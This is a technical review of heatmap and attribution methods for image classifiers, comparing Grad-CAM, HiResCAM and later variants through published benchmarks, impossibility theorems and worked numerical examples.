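In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from flaws of this kind. They retrained a ResNet-50 so that each of 12 triggers would push it toward an unrelated class. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley emoji that made the network predict "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Another four changed the style of the whole photograph, such as an elephant-skin style that produced "ice cream" every time. The remaining four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that produced "cicada" in 30.8% of cases.

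The researchers tested 16 saliency methods on the pasted triggers, in both this network and a VGG-19. They gave each method photographs that already contained the trigger, and measured how well its map correlated with the trigger's true location. They used a simple edge detector as a baseline, and only occlusion consistently beat it. The plain gradient and four other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and most of the rest did no better.

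That is a poor result, but a map can score low and still be useful. One that highlighted only the smiley's mouth would correlate weakly with the full patch, yet it would probably lead a person to the trigger. The 16 methods included Guided Grad-CAM but not plain Grad-CAM. It is unclear how well plain Grad-CAM would have done, because each trigger was about the smallest size at which it locates an object well (64 pixels wide, or the area of four cells in ResNet-50's last grid).

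The researchers also tested nine image-synthesis tools, which create pictures that push the network toward a chosen class. These tools don't need a photograph that contains the trigger, so they can in principle reveal a flaw that nobody suspects. A thousand people viewed the results and tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People did much better than that with the best tools, but no tool led them to the right answer more than half the time on average. No tool generally worked on the style triggers.

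Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools achieve more than saliency methods with less information. Synthesis tools do start with less information, but the benchmark can't show how far apart the two groups are, because it scored one by correlation and the other by people's answers. The researchers also warn that classifiers tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so ordinary flaws may be harder to find. A follow-up paper, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), reports that new entries set a record on the benchmark, but that helping people diagnose triggers reliably remained difficult.

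### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

In medicine, researchers often judge heatmaps by comparing them with a doctor's markings. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared heatmaps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of disease. Grad-CAM located the disease better than the other six, but all seven did worse than a human expert.

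Such a comparison tests the network and the map together. If the heatmap for an X-ray misses a tumor that the radiologist outlined, the map may still be right, because the network may have relied on a hospital tag in the corner, much as Birchfield's network relied on a white square. It is also possible that the network used the tumor and the map is wrong. A high score is ambiguous too, because a map that traces any unusual shape in the lungs would cover the tumor even if the network had relied on the tag.

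*AttributionLab* (2023) describes the same problem for photographs, where people may wrongly accept a map because it marks the object they consider important. Deciding between the two explanations of a low score requires independent evidence of what the network uses. For example, one can cover the tumor or the tag and measure how much the class score changes.

The combined score is still useful to a hospital that wants software to point out disease, because a doctor would look in the wrong place whether the network or the map failed.

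### What a theorem rules out

The values that Integrated Gradients assigns to an image's pixels add up to the difference between the class scores of the image and the baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this property, called completeness, doesn't let a user infer what will happen if a pixel changes.

Take a network with one input pixel, whose value is 0.8, and a baseline of 0. Completeness forces Integrated Gradients to assign the pixel the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0. Here are three possible networks:

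| | Score at 0 | Score at 0.7 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 0.9 | Attribution | Effect of slightly brightening the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | Raises the score |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Network C | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | Lowers the score |

All three networks give the pixel an attribution of 1, so a user can't tell from the attribution which network they have. A fourth network's score could be 0 when the pixel's value is either 0 or 0.8, but still rise steeply around 0.8. The pixel's attribution would then be 0 even though the score is very sensitive to the pixel.

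The theorem extends this to many pixels under the following conditions:

- The method is complete and also linear. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then each pixel gets the value it would get alone. Integrated Gradients meets both conditions, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on the rule from economics that averages over the order in which inputs change.
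- The baseline puts some weight outside the range of pixel values in question. A black baseline usually does.
- The possible networks are varied enough to combine any behavior near the actual pixel value with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

Now suppose a user looks only at the attribution and decides whether the network responds to small changes in a pixel. Call the rule's guaranteed success rate on networks that do respond its sensitivity, and its guaranteed success rate on networks that don't its specificity. The theorem shows that

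$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss already achieves equality, with 0.5 for each, and no rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee anything better.

The theorem describes the worst case, which trained networks may not match, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images. They used each method to predict whether raising or lowering a single pixel would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing, as did the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which the theorem doesn't cover. Single pixels are a strict test, though, since people usually look at whole regions of a map. The theorem can be extended to groups of pixels, but the experiments don't show how badly maps of real networks do on them.

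The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient because the gradient depends only on the network's behavior near the actual image. For sufficiently small changes, the gradient correctly predicts the effect. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM either, since its heatmap isn't a complete attribution over pixels, but this isn't evidence that Grad-CAM predicts the effect of a change.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem is unsurprising, since one number per feature can hardly summarize a complicated function. It shows that attribution also fails for very simple functions when features are correlated, as neighboring pixels usually are, and proposes scoring groups of features together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a related proof about rankings, checked by computer in the language Lean. If equally good models can differ in which of two correlated features matters more,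 no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete all at once.

Despite these results, a user can still change the pixels and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this always works with enough runs, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. In their example of a ten-pixel watermark, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing the pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The test detects such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That is a lot of computing for one small patch, but the attribution alone does not guarantee an answer.

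## From 2020: How Grad-CAM's averaging can mark places the network ignores

Grad-CAM heatmaps can't show what a network responded to, and they can also be wrong about where. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced this second problem to the step that averages each channel's gradients over the whole grid. After that step, a channel has the same weight in every cell, even if the network uses the channel's response in one cell and ignores it in another.

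### One weight for every cell

Suppose a channel responds equally strongly in three of the four cells of a small grid, but the class score depends on its response only in the first:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel's response | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient of the class score | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM: response × average gradient (0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| HiResCAM: response × gradient in that cell | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

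Grad-CAM marks three cells equally. If the network's last layer sums the responses weighted by these gradients, the channel contributes 4 to the score, all of it from cell 1. Setting the responses in cells 2 and 3 to zero would not change the score.

HiResCAM, the method that Draelos and Carin proposed, skips the averaging. It multiplies each response by the gradient for the same cell and then adds up the channels:

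$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}.$$

This is gradient times input, applied to a layer's feature maps instead of the pixels. The remaining steps are the same as in Grad-CAM.

Averaging can also give a cell the wrong sign. If a channel responds with 3 in each of two cells, and the gradients there are 0.6 and −0.2, the average is 0.2 and Grad-CAM gives both cells 0.6. HiResCAM gives them 1.8 and −0.6. The second cell counts against the class, but Grad-CAM shows it as evidence for the class.

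Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues worked out how much information the average loses. They arrange a layer's gradients in a table $G$, with a row for each cell and a column for each channel. Grad-CAM in effect replaces every column with its mean, so all the columns have the same flat spatial pattern and differ only in size. They prove that the best single pattern, estimated from the gradients themselves, approximates $G$ better than the flat one does, unless the flat one is itself the best. On real images, even the best single pattern accounted for only 30% to 35% of the sum of the squared gradients, so the flat pattern accounts for no more than that at the same layer.

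### When HiResCAM is exact

Some networks feed their last convolutional layer directly into one fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every channel in every cell:

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_{kij}\, A^k_{ij}.$$

The gradient of the score with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is then just the weight $w^c_{kij}$. Putting this into the HiResCAM formula gives

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_{kij}\, A^k_{ij},$$

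which is the inner sum in the formula for the score. Each cell's value is therefore exactly what that cell added to the score, and the values add up to the whole score apart from the constant $b_c$. Grad-CAM instead uses the average of a channel's weights over all the cells, a number that plays no part in the network's own calculation.

Draelos and Carin claim this guarantee only at the last convolutional layer of networks with this kind of ending. VGG has three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, so saturation can give a cell a HiResCAM value of zero even though removing its evidence would lower the score. But part of the guarantee holds for any network. If a cell can't affect the score, its gradients are zero, so HiResCAM never marks it.

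At the last layer of ResNet-50, HiResCAM gives the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM, because global average pooling makes each channel's gradient the same in every cell. The same is true of GoogLeNet and DenseNet.

The two methods can differ in VGG and at earlier layers of a ResNet, though the effect may be small. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) found negligible differences between the two methods' heatmaps for images made from malware files, but predicts larger differences at intermediate layers.

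### Why the less faithful map can fit the object better

To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin needed networks for which the heatmaps differ. They took a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, removed the global average pooling, and added a convolutional layer and one fully connected layer. They then trained both networks on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with objects from 20 classes. HiResCAM is exact for these networks.

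The researchers report how far each method's maps are from the true contributions of the cells. The distance is zero for HiResCAM and above zero for Grad-CAM in every class. But the true contributions are the HiResCAM map, so the distance measures how much the two methods differ and doesn't independently test which is right.

They also measured how well the maps overlap with outlines of the objects, using the best brightness cutoff for each method, class and network. Grad-CAM scored higher, with 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet-34 variant and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet-121 variant.

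The four-cell example shows how a less faithful map can get a better score. If a dog covers cells 1 to 3, the Grad-CAM map matches the dog perfectly, while the HiResCAM map covers only a third of it. Grad-CAM highlights the rest of the dog because the channel responds there, even though the network doesn't use those responses.

Draelos and Carin showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps from the ResNet-34 variant, without saying which method had made which. Five workers judged which highlight in each pair was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object. For most classes, they chose Grad-CAM more often on all three questions. For dogs, 71% of answers picked the Grad-CAM highlight as bigger and 14% picked the HiResCAM one, while 53% picked Grad-CAM as more focused on the dog and 26% picked HiResCAM.

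Potted plants were an exception, with people judging the HiResCAM highlight bigger in 68% of answers. In one photograph of a potted plant, Grad-CAM marked only the plant, while HiResCAM showed that the network had also used other parts of the picture. The Grad-CAM map looks better, but it would mislead a person about how the network works.

Draelos and Carin argue against ever using overlap to judge whether an explanation is correct, because a network may rely on something outside the object. But they think the overlap of a faithful map can be used to judge the network, and they take the low scores as a sign that their networks partly rely on the background. That inference is less secure, because overlap is also low if a network uses only a dog's head, or if the cells are too coarse to follow the dog's outline.

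Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared the two methods on PASCAL VOC photographs and on MRI scans of brain tumors. They used EfficientNets, another family of classifiers, and took the feature maps before the last nonlinear function, where the gradients can differ from cell to cell.

| | Photographs, Grad-CAM | Photographs, HiResCAM | Brain scans, Grad-CAM | Brain scans, HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
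| Overlap with the object or tumor | 37.8% | 34.8% | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| Pointing game | 89.0% | 91.4% | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

HiResCAM did better on everything except overlap in the photographs. The objects there fill 44% of the image on average, so a map that spreads widely covers more of them. The tumors fill only about 3% of the scan, so a wide map mostly covers healthy tissue. The overlap score therefore depends partly on whether the map's width suits the object's size.

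Grad-CAM++, a variant that also gives each channel a single weight, had the highest overlap of any method on the photographs, at 42.8%. Its deletion and insertion scores were worse than those of both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. However, the differences in these scores are small and come from only 180 images in each set.

### Heat in the wrong organ

A misplaced heatmap matters more in medicine. In *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, Draelos and Carin (2021) trained a network to find 80 kinds of abnormality in chest CT scans, which are stacks of X-ray slices. The network scores each slice with one fully connected layer and averages the scores. Averaging over $H$ slices only divides every weight by $H$, so HiResCAM is still exact.

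For several lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM marked the heart or the chest wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs. Draelos and Carin suspect that a channel that detects light gray causes this. The abnormalities look light gray against the dark lung, but the heart is lighter still, so the channel responds most strongly there. The fully connected layer can give that channel a high weight where the lungs usually are and a low weight where the heart is. Grad-CAM would replace both weights with their average and put the most heat on the heart.

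The choice of method also affected whether an attempt to improve the network seemed to work. Draelos and Carin retrained it with a penalty for using evidence outside the organs where an abnormality can occur. The share of the marked area inside the right organs rose from 20.7% to 27.6% in the HiResCAM maps, but only from 20.1% to 21.4% in the Grad-CAM maps, so a developer who relied on Grad-CAM would have thought the retraining had barely helped. The HiResCAM maps would be expected to improve more because the penalty was based on them, but the improvement is real because HiResCAM gives the true contributions of this network's cells.

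Before the retraining, HiResCAM's more accurate heatmaps suggested that the network was using body fat to predict atherosclerosis, a disease of the arteries. The network gave a high score to an overweight patient, for whom HiResCAM marked fat in the body wall, and a lower score to a thinner patient with obvious atherosclerosis. Body fat is a risk factor for the disease but isn't a sign of it on a scan. After the retraining, the heat was more concentrated on the artery, and the thinner patient's score rose.

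### Heat where the image can't affect the score

The comparisons so far mostly treat HiResCAM as the right answer. A more independent test is to build a network in which part of the image can't affect the score, so that any heat on that part is a mistake.

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) put four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and ran each through the convolutional layers separately. They computed the class score from the top-left photograph alone. Grad-CAM marked both that photograph and the bottom-right one, which showed the same class but had no connection to the score. The gradients in the bottom-right cells were all zero, but averaging spread the weights from the top-left cells over the whole grid. Gradient times input at the last layer, the same calculation as HiResCAM, put almost all its heat on the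 top-left photograph.

Rao and colleagues also found this fault with ResNet-152, even though that network normally ends in global average pooling. In their version, the score pools only the cells of one photograph, so the gradients are no longer the same in every cell. They note that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for a method to be faithful, since the test doesn't check where the heat falls within the connected photograph.

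Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, prove a related result for a small network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one fully connected layer. The network's weights are random, except that those connecting the lower half of the grid to the score are zero. If the network has more than 20 channels, the expected Grad-CAM value is above zero in every cell whose image patch isn't completely black, including cells in the disconnected half. The minimum expected value grows with the patch's brightness and the number of channels.

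The final ReLU partly explains this result. With random weights, a cell's total is as likely to be negative as positive, and replacing the negative totals with zero makes the average positive. The theorem therefore doesn't mean that every such network has heat in every disconnected cell. It also doesn't directly apply to trained networks.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet with the lower 9 of its 14 rows of cells permanently disconnected from the fully connected layers. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect any class score. The network still classified 66.5% of photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% without the restriction.

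They tested it on two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the upper part and another of the same class at the bottom. One set combined pieces of ImageNet photographs, and the other came from an image generator. The table shows how much of each map fell in the bottom 24%.

| Method | Combined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
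| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Four other methods scored between 18.5% and 32.7%. To calculate each score, the researchers squared the values in the bottom part of the map, added them up and took the square root, then divided the result by the same quantity for the whole map. The scores are therefore not simple shares of the heat. A map with equal heat everywhere would score 49%, so Grad-CAM put much less heat in the disconnected area than a uniform map would, but still a visible amount.

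EigenCAM scored slightly worse than a uniform map. It finds the strongest common pattern in the feature maps without using the class score, so it can't show which animal counts. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomized the final part of a brain-scan classifier, the EigenCAM maps didn't change.

These experiments make Grad-CAM's mistake especially easy to see. Most classifiers don't have a completely disconnected region, and most photographs don't have a second animal of the same class in such a region. In an ordinary VGG, the weights usually vary over the grid without dropping to zero, so Grad-CAM is more likely to exaggerate the influence of some places than to mark places that have none.

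### Blank areas that do affect the score

HiResCAM puts no heat on the disconnected area because the gradients there are zero, but it also leaves other parts of the image blank. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had to disconnect 9 of the 14 rows of cells to cut off only 24% of the pixels, because the receptive fields of the other five rows extend far down the image. HiResCAM gives zero to all nine disconnected rows, so the bottom 61% of the map is blank after upsampling. About 37% of the image therefore has no heat even though its pixels can affect the score through the top five rows.

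HiResCAM correctly shows that the disconnected cells contribute nothing, but the pixels behind those cells can still affect the output. Many of these pixels probably have only a faint influence, although those just below the connected rows could matter a good deal.

In the chest scans, too, HiResCAM can prove that a cell over the lung raised the score, but that cell's value may depend partly on pixels at the edge of the heart beside it. To find out, one would have to change the pixels in each organ and run the network again, or trace the cell's value back through the earlier layers.

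## From 2021: Heatmaps with higher resolution

HiResCAM doesn't spread one average weight over the whole grid as Grad-CAM does, but its grid is just as coarse. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) note in *CAMERAS* that interpolation produces 99.9% of the values in a ResNet heatmap. To get a sharper map, one can enlarge the photograph, read earlier layers with finer grids, or use the photograph to guide the enlargement of the map.

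### Enlarging the photograph

A larger photograph gives the network's last layer a grid with more cells. CAMERAS runs the network on copies of the photograph at seven sizes, up to about 1,000 pixels wide, where ResNet-50's last layer has 32 by 32 cells instead of 7 by 7. It leaves out any copy that the network labels differently from the original. It resizes the feature maps and gradients from the remaining copies to the size of the original photograph and averages each over the copies. It then multiplies the two averages at every position and adds up the channels.

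Jalwana and colleagues report up to 27.5% fewer errors in the pointing game than earlier methods. Their method needs several forward and backward passes, the largest on an image with 20 times as many pixels as the original.

Enlarging the photograph also changes what the map explains. A 483-pixel receptive field covers the whole width of a 224-pixel photograph but only about half the width of a 1,000-pixel one, so each cell responds to a smaller part of the scene in the enlarged copy. The network may give the same label for partly different reasons, and checking the label wouldn't reveal that.

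### Reading earlier layers

ResNet-50 and VGG-16 both have layers with 56 by 56 cells, but Grad-CAM works badly there because it gives each channel one weight for the whole image. LayerCAM (2021) instead uses the gradient at each position, and keeps it only if it is positive:

$$L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(\sum_k \max\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\, 0\Big) A^k_{ij},\; 0\Big).$$

In the earlier example, an edge channel's gradients of 0.3 along a cat's ear and −0.3 along the arm of a sofa cancel out in Grad-CAM. If the channel's activation is 5 in both places, LayerCAM gives the ear 1.5 and the sofa 0. LayerCAM makes such a map at several layers, scales up the values in the maps from the earliest layers, and combines all the maps into one.

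LayerCAM's formula resembles HiResCAM's, but it discards negative contributions before adding up the channels. If one channel adds 1.5 to a cell and another subtracts 1.5, the cell's value is zero in HiResCAM and 1.5 in LayerCAM.

Gradients also get noisier as they propagate back to early layers, and LayerCAM's maps pick up some of that noise. Eshghi and colleagues call this the recurring weakness of high-resolution methods, which can amplify noise when they are only weakly tied to the class.

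### Refining the map from deep layers to shallow ones

Several methods start from the last layer's map, which depends on the class, and use earlier layers only to add detail. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *POLY-CAM*, do this one layer at a time. With $C_l$ for the class map made from layer $l$ alone, the refined map $P_l$ is

$$P_L = C_L, \qquad P_l = N(C_l) \odot U(P_{l+1}),$$

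where $L$ is the last layer, $U$ enlarges a map to the next grid, $\odot$ multiplies two maps position by position, and $N$ divides each value by the average of its block.

Suppose a coarse cell has a value of 0.8 and covers four finer cells, where the earlier layer's map has the values 3, 1, 0 and 0. Dividing these by their average, 1, leaves them unchanged, and multiplying by 0.8 gives refined values of 2.4, 0.8, 0 and 0, which still average 0.8. The deep layer therefore fixes how much heat the block gets, and the earlier layer only distributes it within the block. This keeps strong edges elsewhere in the photograph from dominating the map. But earlier-layer values of 0.03, 0.01, 0 and 0 would give the same result, so a very faint response in an early layer can determine the fine detail.

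Poly-CAM avoids gradients. It weights a channel by masking the photograph with the channel's feature map, once to show only the places where the channel responds and once to hide them, and comparing the class probabilities. For the five VGG-16 layers that Englebert and colleagues used, this takes nearly 3,000 runs of the network per photograph. They tested the method on 2,000 ImageNet photographs:

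| | VGG-16, insertion (higher is better) | VGG-16, deletion (lower is better) | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| LayerCAM | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Poly-CAM | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

These gains are small for a map with 256 times as many values, but the visible difference is much larger. On a photograph of a spotted salamander, all the methods marked the animal, and only Poly-CAM picked out its spots.

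FG-CAM, from Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, takes each channel's contribution in each cell of the last layer and divides it among the values in the layer below that produced it. It repeats this layer by layer, as far as the pixels if desired. If $I_j$ is the contribution of value $j$ in the later layer, value $i$ in the layer below receives

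$$I_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^{+} x_i}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^{+} x_{i'}}\, I_j,$$

where $x_i$ is the value itself and $w_{ij}^{+}$ is the weight connecting the two, or zero if that weight is negative. Suppose a cell with a contribution of 6 depends on three values of 2, 1 and 3, with weights of 1, 4 and −2. The positive products are 2 and 4, so the first value receives 2, the second 4 and the third nothing.

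The next table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score for VGG-16, so higher is better.

| | 14 × 14 grid | 28 × 28 grid | 56 × 56 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.285 | 0.109 | 0.064 |
| LayerCAM | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.429 |
| FG-CAM, starting from Grad-CAM | 0.506 | 0.498 | 0.494 |

FG-CAM's score barely drops as the grid gets finer, and at full pixel resolution it is 0.521, compared with 0.454 for ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation. Its large lead over Grad-CAM is less important than it looks, because few people would use Grad-CAM on a 56 by 56 grid. On deletion alone, LayerCAM does slightly better than FG-CAM on the two finer grids.

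RefineCAM, which *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* introduced in 2026, is the simplest of these methods. It enlarges the maps from a chosen layer and all the deeper ones to the size of the photograph and multiplies them:

$$R_l = \prod_{m \ge l} U(C_m).$$

If an early layer's map has 0.9 on both a cat's ear and a sofa edge, and a deep layer's map has 0.9 on the ear but 0.1 on the sofa edge, multiplying them gives 0.81 for the ear and 0.09 for the sofa edge. The multiplication suppresses the sofa edge, but it can also suppress real evidence. A place with a moderate 0.5 in each of four maps ends up with 0.06, and a place with a value of 0 in any one map stays blank.

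The paper scores maps with ARCC, a new measure that combines how the class probability changes as pixels are altered in order of importance, how similar the map stays when recomputed on a photograph masked by the map, and how little of the image the map covers. On ResNet-18, RefineCAM raised Grad-CAM++'s score from 0.37 to 0.51 and LayerCAM's from 0.52 to 0.55. On Swin-Tiny, a transformer, it lowered the scores of four of five methods. It made Guided Grad-CAM worse on all four networks.

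The comparison is again with maps from the earliest stage of the network, where most CAM methods are weak, so it doesn't show how much RefineCAM improves on an ordinary last-layer heatmap. Multiplying numbers below 1 also tends to shrink a map, which by itself helps with the third part of ARCC.

### Finer-CAM: why this class and not its closest rival?

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same grid but changes what the heatmap explains. Its example is a blue grosbeak, which looks much like another blue bird, the grandala, and differs from it mainly in the wings. A heatmap for "blue grosbeak" marks the blue body, which did raise that score. But the body raised the score for "grandala" just as much, so the heatmap can't explain why the network preferred one to the other.

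Finer-CAM therefore explains the difference between the two scores, $S_c - \gamma S_d$, where $d$ is the rival class and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the rival counts. Because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, each channel's weight becomes

$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\, \alpha_k^d,$$

and the rest of Grad-CAM stays the same. Here is a made-up example with two channels. The blue channel has a weight of 2 for both birds. The wing-pattern channel has a weight of 1.5 for the grosbeak and −0.5 for the grandala.

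| | Body cell | Wing cell |
|---|---|---|
| Response of the blue channel | 4 | 1 |
| Response of the wing-pattern channel | 0 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM total for "blue grosbeak" | 8 | 5 |
| Grad-CAM total for "grandala" | 8 | 1 |
| Finer-CAM, $\gamma = 0.6$ | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Finer-CAM, $\gamma = 1$ | 0 | 4 |

The hottest cell moves from the body to the wing, although the grid has no more cells than before. By default, Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.6 and average the weights over the three most similar classes.

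The heatmap changes a lot with the class chosen for comparison. For an Andean siskin, a small yellow finch, Grad-CAM marked the yellow neck and chest. Comparing the siskin with three similar species, one at a time, moved the heat to the wing, the head and the back respectively. This is desirable because different features separate different pairs of species.

If a cell lowers the grosbeak's score by 1 and the grandala's by 5, its value with $\gamma = 1$ is 4, so Finer-CAM marks it as evidence for the grosbeak over the grandala. Subtracting one Grad-CAM heatmap from the other would miss this cell, because Grad-CAM has already set both negative totals to zero. But someone who reads the Finer-CAM map as an ordinary heatmap would wrongly conclude that the cell supports "blue grosbeak".

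Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of bird photographs and one of cars. To calculate the relative drop, they masked the hottest 5% of pixels and measured how much further the probability of the class fell than that of its closest rival. The last row gives the share of heat that falls inside a box around the bird or car. They measured this share for two of the three sets.

| | Birds-525 | CUB-200 birds | Cars |
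|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, Grad-CAM → Finer-CAM (lower is better) | 0.079 → 0.076 | 0.024 → 0.024 | 0.024 → 0.024 |
| Relative drop (higher is better) | 0.174 → 0.192 | 0.101 → 0.112 | 0.055 → 0.060 |
| Heat inside the box | not measured | 58.2% → 62.9% | 56.1% → 56.5% |

The deletion score barely changes, which is reasonable for a method that is no longer meant to find everything that supports the class. The relative drop improves by about a tenth, but this test is close to what the method optimizes. When Zhang and colleagues compared each bird with only the network's second choice, the relative drop on Birds-525 rose to 0.198. With only the fourth choice, it was 0.174, the same as Grad-CAM. The improvement in heat inside the box is more independent evidence, at least for birds.

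### What "Grad-CAM" means for a vision transformer

A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches keeps the same 14 by 14 grid in every layer, so using an earlier layer doesn't make the heatmap finer. Patches of 8 pixels would give 784 tokens instead of 196, but the network would have to be trained with them, and each layer would compare 16 times as many pairs of tokens.

Grad-CAM needs channels and a grid, but a transformer has only a list of tokens. The usual solution is to drop the extra token that collects information for the class score, arrange the patch tokens in their original rows, and treat each position in a token's list of numbers as a channel. In a common model with 768 numbers per token, this gives 768 feature maps of 14 by 14. The remaining steps are much the same as in standard Grad-CAM, but the user still has to choose where in the network to read the tokens.

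*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes six places in a transformer block where Grad-CAM can be applied: the tokens before attention mixes them, the attention weights, the output of each attention unit, and the tokens at three later points. These are different quantities. For instance, attention weights measure how much one token draws on another, while the tokens hold features. A widely used software library reads the tokens just before attention.

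The researchers searched more than 550 papers and found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a similar method to vision transformers. Most didn't fully explain how they did it. Two papers can therefore both show a "Grad-CAM heatmap" of the same transformer that was calculated in different ways, and a reader often can't tell which method each paper used.

Grad-CAM can return a blank image if it is applied at the wrong layer of a vision transformer. In many of these models, the class score depends only on the extra token, so the patch tokens at the output of the last block cannot affect the score and their gradients are all zero. Using the tokens from just before the last attention layer avoids this.

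Even with a sensible choice, a hot cell is harder to interpret than in a convolutional network. Each earlier block mixes information across all the tokens, so heat on the token for a dog's ear may partly reflect something elsewhere in the picture. Wall and colleagues expect the link between a token and its own patch to weaken with depth.

### Results as of November 2026

Two methods from November 2026 show how uneven progress has been. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Sahar, Madni and colleagues, 2026) introduces ADAPT-CAM, which focuses on choosing better channel weights for each image but still uses the 7 by 7 grid of a ResNet-50 or the patch grid of a transformer, with no added cells. It favors channels with strong, stable gradients and high local contrast, and gradually reduces the influence of the rest. The final map still gives each channel a single weight for the whole grid, so the fault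 that HiResCAM corrects can recur.

| ResNet-50, 500 ImageNet photographs | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Average Drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.508 | 0.093 | 54.1% |
| Score-CAM | 0.523 | 0.116 | 48.9% |
| EigenCAM | 0.458 | 0.088 | 56.0% |
| ADAPT-CAM | 0.530 | 0.084 | 19.1% |

On insertion and deletion, ADAPT-CAM is within the margin of error of the best older method. Its big lead is in Average Drop, which darkens the photograph wherever the map is dark and measures how far the class probability falls. A map that marks the entire photograph gets a perfect score because nothing is darkened. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* compared several measures on artificial images of colored shapes on busy backgrounds, where the correct map was known, and Average Drop agreed least with the correct map. ADAPT-CAM's lead may therefore mostly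 show that its maps cover more of the object.

The transformer results look stronger. On DINOv2, the deletion score fell to 0.104, compared with 0.315 for the best alternative, a difference far too large to be chance. Sahar and colleagues also tested a second transformer, ViT-B/16, and say they read the patch tokens at the output of the last block. Those tokens would have zero gradients in a network that scores classes from the extra token alone, so either their ViT-B/16 uses the patch tokens for its score or they read them somewhere else. Wall and colleagues found this same kind of ambiguity.

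SVD-Fusion CAM, by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, does add cells. It starts from the table $G$ of gradients for every cell and channel, and keeps only its $k$ strongest patterns:

$$\hat{G}_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where $u_i$ is a pattern over the cells, $v_i$ is a mixture of channels and $\sigma_i$ is the pattern's strength. It multiplies these cleaned gradients by the channels' responses, as HiResCAM does with the full ones. It then averages the map from the last layer with one from an earlier layer, whose grid is about 30 by 30.

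| | Photographs, pointing game | Brain scans, pointing game | Brain scans, deletion (lower is better) | Brain scans, insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 91.4% | 25.4% | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, last layer only | 91.2% | 25.8% | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 94.7% | 43.3% | 0.51 | 0.85 |

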